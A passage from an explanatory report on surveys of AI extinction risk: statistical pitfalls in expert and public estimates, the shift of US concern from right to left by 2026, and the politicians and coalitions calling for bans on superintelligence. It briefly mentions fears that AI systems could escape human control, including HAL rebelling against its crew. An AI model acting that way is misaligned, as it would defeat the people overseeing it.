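The answer options also push the mean toward 50%. The midpoints of the seven ranges are 2.5, 12.5, 30, 50, 70, 87.5 and 97.5, which average 50. Random answers would therefore give an expected mean of 50%, almost the same as the 50.5% that Kestin and Soares found before the talk. The audience surely didn't answer at random, since 93% of it agreed on the policy question. But an audience that spread its answers across the options because it was very unsure would produce the same mean as one that had thought hard and settled on even odds. The ranges also can't record very low estimates, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million counts as 2.5%.

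### How AI researchers answer

Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered the version closest to the Harvard question. Unlike the Harvard question, it did not assume that companies proceed unimpeded, and respondents could enter any number. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, randomly assigned other researchers slightly different wordings, one of which set a limit of a hundred years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% or 10% for every version.

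AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. The median answer to the general wording was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three wordings, 51% of the 1,489 researchers who gave an estimate put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

AI researchers' median estimate of the risk doubled from 5% to 10%, but their mean estimate rose by only about 2 points. Many respondents give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. In the new survey, 51% gave at least 10%, so a small shift in the answers would have brought the median back below 10%.

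The sample is also less reliable than its size suggests. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the 2023 survey for other reasons, including how it framed the extinction question. The experiment with odds somewhat supports this objection, because AI Impacts asks for probabilities and nobody has tested what researchers would answer if they had to fill in "1 in X".

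| Who answered | What AI causes | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public panel, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 35% (presumably the median) | – |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2050 | 70% | – |
| 912 college graduates, asked for a percentage | Extinction | 2100 | 2% | – |
| The same sample, asked for odds | Extinction | 2100 | 1 in 30 million | – |
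| 80 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| 80 superforecasters, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.13% | – |
| 89 people at the Harvard talk, before it | Extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies are unimpeded | None | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% | 18.3% |

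Non-specialists who haven't chosen to attend a talk on AI risk seem to give lower probabilities than specialists. College graduates gave a lower median than AI researchers did, though for a narrower event with a deadline, and the public panel of 2026 gave a much lower probability of a serious AI accident than the experts did.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

In both surveys of AI researchers, the mean is well above the median. Take ten people who give these estimates, in percent:

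$$0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 20,\ 50,\ 90$$

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which are 2 and 5, so it is 3.5%. The mean is the sum divided by ten:

$$\frac{0+0+1+1+2+5+10+20+50+90}{10} = \frac{179}{10} = 17.9\%$$

The two people who answered 50% and 90% contribute 140 of the 179 points. Without the most pessimistic person, the mean drops from 17.9% to 9.9%, while the median falls only from 3.5% to 2%. Probabilities can't go below zero, so a pessimist can raise a low mean much more than an optimist can lower it.

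This group's mean estimate of the chance of doom is 18%, but its median is below 4%, so a journalist could use the same answers to write a frightening story or a reassuring one. The median better describes a typical respondent. The mean makes sense if you think each respondent is equally likely to have the right model of the world. If one of ten people says 90%, for example, the mean gives full weight to the 10% chance that this person is right. That is reasonable for ten experts who have each thought about the problem for years, but harder to defend for a thousand people who spent six seconds on the question.

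Means are especially sensitive to careless answers. Suppose 5% of the people in an online poll are bogus respondents who type random numbers between 0 and 100. Their answers average about 50, so they add 2.5 points to the mean, which is more than the college graduates' median estimate for AI.

Sincere people who have no idea can do even more. In 1999, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that people who answer "50%" often mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of "who knows?", rather than that the event is as likely as a coin landing heads. Suppose that 30 people out of 100 have no idea whether AI will end humanity and say 50%, while the other 70 say 2%. The mean is then

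$$0.3 \times 50 + 0.7 \times 2 = 16.4\%$$

The invented group's mean of 16% is nearly the same as the mean among AI researchers in 2023, but nobody in the group thinks the risk is close to 16%. The median of 2% would describe the group better, but it would not show that almost a third of the group has no opinion.

The Harvard survey is especially prone to this problem because it labelled the middle range "roughly a coin flip". Before the talk, people's average confidence in their own estimates was 2.7 on a scale from 1 ("a pure guess") to 5. Some people who chose the coin flip may have meant that they didn't know. Pollsters could find out by asking everyone who answers 50% whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or are unsure.

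### What can the numbers be used for?

Even so, there is a good argument for asking survey respondents for probabilities. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski 2004) defends the practice and criticises questions that offer only verbal answers. One person's "somewhat likely" may be another's "unlikely", whereas 20% is at least the same number for everyone. For events such as losing a job within a year, researchers can also check later whether about a fifth of the people who said 20% lost their jobs. Nobody can do this for extinction, and people have no experience of it to draw on.

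The numbers are most useful when researchers repeat the same question in the same format. If the college graduates' median had risen from 2% to 6% on identical wording, the rise would reflect some change, even if neither figure measured their beliefs well. The 6-point rise at Harvard is similarly informative about that audience on that evening, although the 50% starting point is not. Researchers can also compare groups that answer the same question, as in the 2026 panel.

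Trends will be harder to interpret from now on because one figure, 10%, has become famous. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) used the figure in its headline, and its summary changed the timeframe to "this decade", which would leave about four years rather than ten. A person who answers "10%" in the next poll may be repeating a headline and may have no particular timeframe in mind.

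At most, the surveys of the public show that a typical educated respondent regards extinction from AI as unlikely and that a minority gives it a substantial chance. A government can't use these estimates to work out how much to spend on preventing extinction from AI. That calculation multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, so an error by a factor of 600,000 in the probability produces an equally large error in the result.

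## How does concern differ between left and right?

In 2023, Americans on the right were at least as worried about existential risk from AI as those on the left. By September 2026, the left was clearly more worried, mainly because concern about extinction had risen among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. The gap is still modest. Most Trump voters see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and nearly four in ten liberals don't say they are concerned about it.

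### In 2023, concern leaned right

In May 2023, Reuters and Ipsos asked Americans whether AI was a threat to humanity. Business Insider reported that 70% of those who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 thought so, as did 60% of those who voted for Joe Biden. The true gap may have been wider. If the poll included bogus respondents who said yes to everything and claimed to have voted for the winner, they would have raised the figure for Biden voters.

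Republicans were also more worried about AI in general in 2023, when 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

In another poll that summer, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to agree that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race (75% and 78%). YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters in July for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours a cautious approach to AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The institute has reason to welcome both high overall concern and agreement between the parties, because Congress is more likely to act on a concern that both parties' voters share. But there is no sign that the institute distorted the gap. According to Vox's *What normal Americans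 — not AI companies — want for AI*, 42% of the sample sided with Trump and 47% with Biden, or about 420 and 470 people. With groups of that size, the margin of error for the gap is nearly 6 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be chance.

Conservatives in 2023 had concerns about AI besides extinction. In a Morning Consult poll that September, 47% of Trump's supporters and 27% of Biden's said AI would make them trust the 2024 election results less, according to Axios' *Exclusive new poll* (2023). Someone worried about the election could easily tell Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, but tell YouGov they weren't concerned about the end of the human race.

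### How the gap opened on the left

In YouGov polls, the share of liberals who said they were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

The margin of error for a gap between two groups depends on the size of each group:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

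Assume 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, roughly what a YouGov sample of 1,100 adults would contain. For the 2026 figures, the margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{300} + \frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{300}} = 0.079$$

or about 8 points. Weighting widens this somewhat, perhaps to 10 points, but a 17-point gap is still well outside it. The result doesn't depend much on the assumed sizes, because even with 110 people in each group, and after allowing for weighting, the gap would be larger than chance would normally produce.

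The 3-point gap in 2023, by contrast, would be outside the margin of error only if each group had at least 2,100 people. YouGov asked the question twice that April, first of 20,810 adults and then of 1,000, and only the first sample was large enough to detect a gap that small. Whichever survey the figures come from, liberals and conservatives were close together in 2023.

The 20-point swing between the two years is also too large to be chance. With 300 people in each of the four groups, its margin of error is about 11 points, or 14 to 15 after allowing for weighting.

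The gap had begun to open before the AI incidents of summer 2026. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 adults between 18 February and 1 March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The weighted sample included about 675 Democrats and 720 Republicans, so the margin of error for the gap is about 5 points, or 7 after accounting for weighting, and the 9-point difference is probably real. But the question didn't mention AI, and some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

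Politico's September poll, which The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down by 2024 vote, also found more concern on the left. On each side, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Most of the gap was in the share who saw a significant risk, which was 26% on the left and 17% on the right. Another 29% on the left and 27% on the right saw a moderate risk. Adding these figures gives 72% on the left and 61% on the right who saw at least a moderate risk, roughly the reverse of the Reuters/Ipsos result three years earlier.

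### Where do the parties still agree?

On some questions about AI in general, the party gap is small or absent. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI. A year later, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say this.

In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison also found almost no difference between the parties. They asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society, and 49% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 47% of Republicans chose one of the two highest ratings. They concluded that AI "continues to be a relatively nonpartisan issue". The survey took place in October 2025 but the report came out in June 2026, so the conclusion may already have been out of date.

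Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more recent and shows how much the gap between the parties depends on the question. In June and July 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years. With samples of 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, the margin of error for the gap is about 7 points after weighting, so there may be no real difference. But 80% of the same Democrats and 58% of the same Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

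An Associated Press and NORC poll on 24–28 September found a gap of similar size on the pace of AI development. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast". The question doesn't measure existential concern, because a person can object to the pace over jobs or schools, and a person who fears extinction may think a fast American programme is the safest option. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times) quotes Kelly Opp, a Republican who thinks people will overuse AI and become lazy, but adds that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

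In the same poll, most Democrats and most Republicans said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. They differed more on other goals. Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to stress the environment.

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), nearly all registered voters picked a party, with 51% saying the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% saying the Republicans would. Many of them presumably chose the party they disliked less and would have answered "neither" in the AP-NORC poll.

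| When | Survey and answer | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos: AI threatens humanity | 60% | 70% | Right +10 |
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute: AI could eventually threaten human existence | 75% | 78% | Right +3 |
| 2023 | YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% | Right +3 |
| 2023 | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | Right +13 |
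| June 2025 | Pew Research Center: the same | 51% | 50% | Left +1 |
| October 2025 | Eom and colleagues: one of the two highest risk ratings | 49% | 47% | Left +2 |
| February–March 2026 | YouGov: concerned about a technology ending humanity | 46% | 37% | Left +9 |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center: negative impact on the US | 41% | 36% | Left +5 |
| September 2026 | Politico: at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | Left +11 |
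| September 2026 | YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | Left +17 |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC: AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Left +22 |

The rows compare liberals with conservatives, Democrats with Republicans, or voters for rival candidates, so they don't form a single series. Still, wherever the two sides differed, the right was more concerned in 2023 and the left was more concerned in 2026.

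### Why did the left become more worried?

There are several plausible explanations, but none of these surveys tested one directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

One possible explanation for the difference is that people judge AI partly by who is in charge of it. Trump has dismissed calls for more regulation because he wants to stay ahead of China. Republicans may worry less about AI when they trust the president, and Democrats may worry more when they don't. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center. The share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI also fell by 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, a period that includes Trump's return to office.

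This explanation fits Republicans' views of AI in daily life better than it fits liberals' fear of extinction. Among Democrats, concern on Pew's question rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when Biden was president, and by only 5 points over the next two years. Conservatives' concern about extinction was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, even though Trump had returned to office. Nine months into Trump's term, Eom and colleagues still found the two parties about equally concerned. Perhaps his stance mattered only once AI became a prominent political dispute, but that would be a different explanation.

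Distrust of technology billionaires is another possible explanation for the difference between left and right. In YouGov's survey of early 2026, 70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on economic inequality. But distrust of the industry was already widespread in 2023, when 82% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, yet there was no party gap in that poll on the threat to humanity. In December 2025, more than four in ten voters in each party expected AI to widen the income gap, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

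This explanation works only if distrust of the executives grew faster on the left than on the right, perhaps because liberals came to see them as Trump's allies. That is quite possible, but showing it would require polls that asked supporters of both parties the same question about the executives several times since 2023.

People may also take their views from party leaders, which is reasonable because most voters have no time to study AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, which Trump rejected. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* observes that left-wing politicians are now more likely to call for moratoria on AI development, while the Trump administration has mostly let it proceed. Conservatives have received more mixed messages. Common Dreams reported that Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon headlined a September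 forum on AI alongside Sanders. These differences in messaging could explain why concern rose among liberals but held steady among conservatives.

Liberals' concern was rising before the disputes of September 2026, which is a problem for any version of this explanation that starts with them. In the Fox poll of December 2025, the share of liberals who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 13 points in two years, compared with 7 points among all voters. Politicians also follow their voters, so Sanders may have taken up the issue partly because his supporters were already worried.

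A survey experiment could test whether political leaders influence concern. Pollsters would tell a random half of respondents that Sanders had warned of extinction from AI, tell the other half nothing, and compare the two halves' answers among liberals and among conservatives. In April 2023, YouGov ran a similar experiment on a proposed six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% among respondents asked only about the pause and 61% among those also told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one. The difference is small, but party leaders would probably have a larger effect than technology leaders.

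Democrats' worries about other effects of AI may also have increased their fear of extinction. In an Associated Press poll from September 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. About four in ten Republicans were highly concerned. Rising electricity use doesn't make human extinction more likely, but someone who dislikes AI because of a data center may be more willing to believe other bad things about it.

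*Study Report*, Travis M.'s study of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking, provides some support for this. In October 2025, participants rated how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, including scams, job losses and superintelligence. People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. The study didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show that one worry causes another. Some people may also choose high numbers on every scale.

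Finally, some people may have changed their ideology rather than their views on AI, but this probably can't explain most of the change. Of 300 liberals in 2023, 42%, or 126, were concerned. For newcomers alone to raise the share to 61%, 146 people already concerned about AI would have to become liberal. Alternatively, 93 of the 174 unconcerned liberals would have to stop being liberal. Few people choose their ideology because of AI, so such large and selective shifts are hard to believe, though smaller ones may have added a few points.

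Researchers can rule this out by interviewing the same people repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in early 2026 and again that summer, and classified them by a stable measure of party. The party gap in negative expectations of AI was 7 points in the first survey and 5 in the second, so it didn't grow over those four months. A panel that began in 2023 and asked about extinction would be much more useful.

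The explanation based on party leaders seems the most promising, because it can explain both why concern rose among liberals and why it didn't change among conservatives. But it is also the easiest to invent after the fact, since there is nearly always a politician whose statements match the trend.

### Does politics matter more than religion, sex, age or use of AI?

In the Clearer Thinking study, Travis M. averaged each person's answers about the 16 problems and used a regression to estimate the effect of each trait on concern while holding the others constant. The traits included age, sex, education, income, religiosity, knowledge of AI and three measures of political conservatism. Together they explained only 8% of the variation in concern, and none of the political measures had a statistically significant effect. Being a woman and being spiritual predicted slightly more concern.

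Clearer Thinking takes this as evidence that AI isn't a partisan issue, but a significant party gap is compatible with politics explaining very little. Suppose half of a group are liberals, 61% of them concerned, and half are conservatives, 44% of them concerned. The average is 52.5%, and each side is 8.5 points away from it. The share of the variation that ideology explains is

$$\frac{0.085^2}{0.525 \times 0.475} = 0.029$$

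or about 3%. This is because most of the variation is among people on the same side, between the liberals who are concerned and those who aren't. A pollster can therefore find a clear 17-point gap even though knowing someone's ideology is little help in guessing whether they are worried.

With only 403 people, the study could also easily have missed a modest gap, such as the 9 points YouGov found a few months later. And because the three measures of conservatism overlap, the regression may not be able to attribute an effect to any one of them. But Travis M. also checked each problem separately, and more conservative people were less worried about only two of the 16, inequality and discrimination. Their concern about superintelligence wasn't noticeably different.

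Religion is modestly linked to concern. In the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 32% of evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI could be dangerous, compared with 24% of non-evangelical Christians. Politics may explain some of that difference, since evangelicals lean Republican and Trump voters were more worried at the time. In the Clearer Thinking study, spirituality predicted concern about superintelligence, but religiosity did not. It isn't clear why, and people mean many things by "spiritual".

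Women are somewhat more worried than men, and a larger share of Democrats are women, but this explains very little of the party gap. In the Wisconsin survey, 51% of women and 45% of men gave AI one of the two highest risk ratings. Women made up 64% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans in a June 2026 poll of likely voters, according to AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026). If concern is 6 points higher among women, a 17-point larger share of women raises overall concern among Democrats by only about 1 point.

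Age differences can be larger than political ones, but their direction depends on the question. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. But *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that when Pew asked about AI in daily life in 2023, 61% of older people were worried, compared with 42% of young adults. Young adults were also far more worried than older people about humanity ending from any cause, so their fear of extinction wasn't specific to AI.

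Liberals were no more worried about extinction than conservatives in 2023, even though younger people, who tend to worry about it more, lean Democratic. This suggests that conservatives may have been more worried than liberals of the same age.

Since then, young adults have also become more negative about AI in general. On Pew's question, concern among people under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Gallup (2026) also found that views had become more negative over the past year, especially among young adults. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of people under 30 and 60% of people aged 60 and over thought AI was developing too fast. That 10-point gap is less than half the gap between Democrats and Republicans on the same question. In the Wisconsin survey, the age gap was larger than the party gap, with 13 points between the youngest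 and oldest groups and less than 2 between the parties.

The relationship between AI use and concern is harder to interpret. In summer 2026, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month told Annenberg that its impact on the country would be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. That gap is five times the party gap on the same question. But in YouGov's 2023 survey, frequent users were more worried about extinction than other people, and in the Morning Consult poll that year, the share who were "very concerned" about AI was about the same at every level of chatbot use. Using AI may make people more optimistic about its everyday effects without making them less afraid of extinction, or people who dislike AI may have stopped using it since 2023.

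Use of AI also differs by ideology. YouGov (2026) found in March that very liberal people were more likely than very conservative people to have tried AI (71% vs. 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% vs. 28%). If regular users were 25 points less negative about AI than everyone else, the 10-point gap in regular use would make the very liberal only 2 or 3 points more negative than the very conservative.

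## Who has warned of the risk, and from which political and moral positions?

Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Socialists, evangelical pastors, trade unions and a retired admiral have signed similar warnings. Their reasons differ, and some of the best-known among them worry more about jobs or the power of a few billionaires than about extinction. So far they agree on little except that AI is dangerous and that the government should oversee it.

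### The joint statements

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, organised the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but the companies developing them did not pause. The request was specific and had a fixed length, which made the letter easy to argue with. The letter also asked for auditing and certification of AI systems, legal liability for the harm they do, public money for safety research, and institutions that could cope with the economic and political disruption.

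Two months later, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, asked for much less. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted them to know that many experts were worried and that everyone else knew it too. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort for AI. But signing the statement committed nobody to a policy. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both signed, and their companies continued to build more powerful models.

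The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, is nearly as short but asks for a policy. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. They don't have to agree on who would enforce the prohibition or how to measure consensus. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, takes it to mean roughly that, under present conditions, nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He thinks it is worth establishing that many people believe this, even without a concrete proposal.

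People could sign the statement without fearing extinction. Its introduction lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment, losses of freedom, dignity and control, national security risks and "even potential human extinction", so a union organiser and a philosopher could sign for unrelated reasons.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists many of the early signatories, including Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, five Nobel laureates and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Transformer discloses that its publisher receives money from the institute that organised the statement. The Future of Life Institute added in its newsletter that the signatories also included seven former members of Congress, from both parties, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic,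 Google DeepMind and Meta.

There were 32,214 signatures when thezvi wrote and 134,015 in a later count by the Future of Life Institute. At one point the total included 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Even if all the signers were American adults, they would make up only about one in 2,000 American adults.

### Later cross-party statements

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, and the Future of Life Institute published it in March. One of its 33 principles repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support. None of the 33 mentions extinction, but about eight concern loss of control or choices that humanity could never reverse. The rest cover topics such as monopolies, chatbots that manipulate children, privacy, and the legal liability of AI companies.

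The wide range of demands helps explain why such different people and groups signed. They include Bannon, Rice and Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Progressive Democrats of America, the American Federation of Teachers, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The Project Liberty Institute also signed, but noted that some provisions on liability and competition still needed to be worked out. In the press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) described the signatories as an extraordinary collection of organisations. He works for the Future of Life Institute, as do at least 14 other individual endorsers.

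The same institute organised the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists scheduled speakers from both parties, including the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. The institute also organised the pause letter, the Statement on Superintelligence and the declaration, and many of the same people took part, so the four are not independent signs of a broad movement.

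The next day, ten members of the House of Representatives, seven Democrats and three Republicans, published a letter urging congressional leaders to pass AI legislation. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, they called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot and asked for stronger "oversight, security, and transparency". Signing the letter probably carried more political risk than signing the institute's statements, because the signatories were in office and their own leaders could hold it against them. But the letter asked for less than those statements did. It focused on threats to critical infrastructure and did not call for a pause or a ban.

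### The progressive left

Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, came to worry about extinction through his concerns about economics. In an earlier op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats*, he asked, among other questions, whether humans might lose control of the planet, and recalled HAL, the computer that rebels against its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. By 2 December 2026, when he called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate, he was warning that it threatened the existence of the human race, as well as jobs, privacy, children and democracy, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

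Sanders starts from the developers' own admissions that they don't fully understand their systems and are losing control of them. In 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Sanders adds that the companies won't stop on their own because they are chasing profit, and that the public has had almost no say. He concludes that Congress must stop them.

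A bill written by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has set safety rules, and make it U.S. policy to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The signatories of the 2025 statement had asked for a prohibition that could be lifted, rather than a permanent one.

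The ban is also broader than it sounds. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most people use the word for something far beyond human ability. Read literally, the definition might cover existing AI systems, since they outperform most people at programming, mathematics and translation.

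Sanders blames the "Big Tech oligarchs", but his case for a ban doesn't depend on this, because a system that nobody can control is dangerous whether a billionaire, a university or a government built it. The bill would forbid all of them to build one. His distrust of the executives matters more to his view that voluntary promises aren't enough. To address economic inequality, he has separately proposed a national wealth fund paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

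In his December speech, Sanders conceded that AI might turn out well without new safeguards, as his critics say, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". This argument holds even if catastrophe is unlikely, provided that a pause does little harm. Opponents reply that a pause would do great harm because China would overtake the United States. Sanders therefore needs an agreement with China, and he points out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached one on nuclear weapons.

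Some coverage exaggerated the news that preceded the speech. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reported only that Amodei had delayed the main training run of the company's next model by at least six weeks.

### Mainstream Democrats

Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wants to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place", as Common Dreams quoted him in September 2026. He fears "grave harm" and wants mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. He also called for urgent talks with China on both, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

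His reasoning is close to the usual case for regulating medicines or aircraft: a powerful product can do serious damage, its makers have an incentive to cut corners, and nobody has yet written the rules. On this view, Congress is as much at fault as the companies. The argument doesn't depend on extinction being likely, or even possible, and it allows development to continue once the rules exist. Representative Ro Khanna of California makes the comparison directly, calling for a new agency like those for nuclear energy and airplanes. Sanders, by contrast, would permanently ban the most powerful systems, however well they did in tests.

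Other Democrats warn about people misusing AI. Senator Amy Klobuchar has been working on a bill about nuclear and biological threats that AI could make easier to carry out. The bill would require developers to test their models with government experts. This could prevent a catastrophe, but in her scenario a person would cause it using AI.

*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren moved closer to Sanders by backing a pause on advanced AI the day after the Pro-Human Assembly. In December, she argued that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive showed why Congress could not trust technology billionaires to police themselves, but that dispute was about whether powerful chips could have ended up in China, not about AI escaping control.

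AP reports that several Democrats who may run for president in 2028 have also rushed out AI plans. They may be sincere, but a warning that helps a politician win a primary is weaker evidence of what they believe than one that loses them allies.

### The populist right

Bannon's warnings contradict Trump, who has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), Bannon calls AI "the central issue of our time" and says that "we are summoning the demon". But he then asks whether the "tech bros" or the American people control the country. On his podcast, he has also called AI the most dangerous technology in history and warned that it could "crush the working class", according to AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns*.

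Bannon has at least three fears: a superhuman machine, an unelected elite and mass unemployment. He doesn't clearly rank them. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that he told the audience at the assembly "We're not doomers" and complained about the arrogance of technology executives.

Bannon's remedy is nationalist. In NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he asks for immediate executive action, then legislation, and perhaps a regulator modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission. He would cut China off from American technology, which he thinks would give the United States time to write its rules. He would also expel Chinese nationals from American AI companies, which could backfire by giving China some of the world's best AI researchers. NPR cites a study in which 87 of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked in the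 United States in 2019 were still at American institutions years later.

Two of Bannon's positions are hard to reconcile. He signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but he told NPR that he doesn't want to halt American AI development. He could mean that American companies should keep building AI as long as they stop short of superintelligence. But several of those companies say that superintelligence is their goal, so at some point he would have to choose between prohibiting it and letting them pursue it.

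Sanders and Bannon also interpret the industry's warnings in opposite ways. Sanders thinks executives who say their product might kill everyone are admitting something against their own interest. Bannon suspects the largest companies want regulation because it would keep smaller competitors out. Both could be partly right, since an executive can believe in the danger and still hope to profit from regulation.

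Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the better example of a politician whose warnings sound existential but mostly concern the standing of working people. In a speech in September 2025, he attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the body and mind. He said that this ideal "rejects the common man's worth" (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5*, 2025). UnHerd (2025) reports that he predicted a "new kind of caste system", in which truckers, cashiers and junior professionals lose their place while the "tech barons" become more powerful than ever.

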